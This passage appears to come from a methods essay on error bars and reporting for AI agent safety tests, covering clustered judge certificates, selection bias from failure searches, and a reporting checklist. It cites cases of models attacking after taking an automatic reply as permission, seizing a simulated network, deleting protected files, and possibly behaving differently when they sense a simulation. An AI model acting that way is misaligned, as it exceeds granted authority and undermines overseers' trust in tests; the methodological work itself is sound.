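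The failure appeared on a collection of 512 web runs on 32 tasks, with a correlation of 0.80. Under a certificate that assumed independence, the judge could decide 98% of the runs within an error budget of 20%, and the risk of exceeding that budget was supposed to be at most 5%. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the judge's error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the resamples. With a budget of 10%, the error rate exceeded the budget in 6.9% of resamples. On mildly clustered collections, this happened in at most 3.2% of resamples.

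The 17.5% only approximates the rate at which the guarantee fails, because each resample has its own sampling error and its error rate can exceed the budget when the true one does not. The result still shows that 32 tasks were too few to support the stated confidence. In simulations where the true error rate was known, the researchers tried three designs meant to break the certificate, and none did. They attribute this to a strict correction for testing 40 possible thresholds, which leaves a wide margin. A certificate that tested a single threshold would have less protection.

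The paper's certificate resamples whole tasks. In simulations it was wrong in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. But methods with an exact guarantee for clustered data, such as keeping one run per task, could not certify anything on any of the seven real collections. Choosing between these two kinds of method is the same choice as the one between the Wilson interval and Hoeffding's 30% in the test with 30 failures.

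But if the judge made no errors below some threshold, no resample contains an error, so the resampling certificate passes that threshold however few tasks there are. On a collection with seven test tasks, it certified 62% of the runs for a budget of 10%. The paper marks that figure as outside the range it has validated. But even 20 error-free tasks leave an upper limit of 13.9% unless one assumes something about how errors are spread, so certifying a budget of 10% with 20 tasks always requires such an assumption.

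### What no error bar covers

Evaluators rarely draw tasks at random. For safety tests, they write scenarios by hand to cover a list of risks, or they search for situations in which agents fail. Searching is sensible because a random sample of ordinary use might contain no dangerous situations, but the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent would meet 1,000 situations in use. It fails half the time in 50 of them and 1% of the time in the other 950, so its overall failure rate is about 3.5%. An evaluator tries each situation once and keeps only those in which the agent failed. On average, these include 25 of the 50 high-failure situations and 9 or 10 of the other 950. The agent will fail about 36% of fresh runs on the selected situations. With enough runs, the error bar around 36% will be very narrow, even though 36% is about ten times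 the failure rate in use. The evaluator could have estimated the 3.5% rate from the first attempts, but only with a record of the situations in which the agent didn't fail.

The games in *Fig* come from a deliberate search of this kind. Gu and colleagues change the rules, incentives and opponents until a behaviour becomes advantageous, and they discard candidate scenarios that fail their checks. Their 45.2% is therefore the rate at which models take an opportunity built for them. In scenarios with a matching control game, the changes raised the attempt rate by 10.9 points (interval 4.2 to 18.1). That increase is more informative about the method than the 45.2% is about the models.

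SkillSafetyBench had a milder form of selection. Jin and colleagues tried their attacks on strong agents during construction and would have redesigned any risk domain in which no attack succeeded. They did not require every case to succeed, and no domain needed a redesign.

Searching for failures also biases comparisons between agents. If an evaluator collects scenarios in which an old agent failed, some of those failures were due to chance, so the old agent would fail less often if rerun on them. A new agent that is no safer would show the same improvement over the old agent's original results, and the evaluator could wrongly attribute it to the new agent's training. Running both agents afresh on the scenarios removes this part of the bias, but the comparison still favors the new agent because the scenarios target the old agent's particular weaknesses.

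Error bars also don't capture the effect of conditions that stay the same in every run. In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. If the reply had been a plain refusal, the rate might have been lower than 29.2%. The main limitation AISI names is that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently.

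A fault in the setup works the same way. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports on another AISI test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. For 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the exact interval is 74% to 100%. But in every run, a misconfiguration had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The interval is correct for an attacker who starts inside the network, but the 23 successes don't support a precise estimate for one who starts outside it.

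OpenAI's Codex simulation comes closest to sampling real use, because it uses tasks that people gave to an agent. However, those people work at OpenAI, so a low flag rate among them may not carry over to customers with other habits or to anyone trying to make the agent misbehave. Socket similarly notes that the findings do not establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment.

### What a report must state

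To check a failure rate, a reader needs enough information to recompute the interval and judge what population it applies to. For an agent safety test, that means at least the following.

- Whether the rate is meant for these scenarios only or for a wider set, and which set.
- The number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, and any grouping above the scenario, such as a shared template, code repository or environment seed.
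- How the evaluator found the scenarios, including how many candidates they tried and dropped, and whether earlier failures guided the choice.
- What counts as a failure, and whether the denominator is runs, scenarios or actions.
- The number of failures in each scenario. If that is too long to print, the number of scenarios with at least one failure and the count in the worst one.
- The method behind the interval, the unit it treats as independent, the confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided.
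- For a test without failures, the limit that treats each scenario as a single observation. A lower limit can stand beside it if the report gives the assumed correlation and its source.
- How many runs crashed or went unscored, for each agent, and what happens to the rate if they all count as failures.
- The conditions that were the same in every run, such as disabled safeguards, automatic replies and the agent's starting access.

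If scenarios have unequal numbers of runs, the report also needs to state the weighting. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, define attack success rates with both weightings for their tests of coding agents. They also list incomplete cases with the reason for each, and warn that excluding these cases can bias the rate.

If the evaluator had written the 20 scenarios from a list of common file operations, they could report: "The agent deleted protected files in 30 of 1,000 runs, or 3.0%. The 95% interval for file tasks of this kind is 0.7% to 12% (Wilson, 50 effective runs, clustered by scenario). We wrote 20 scenarios from a list of common file operations, dropped none, and ran each 50 times. Every run finished. All 30 failures came from two scenarios, 24 in one and 6 in the other. For these 20 scenarios alone, the 95% interval is 2.2% to 3.8%."
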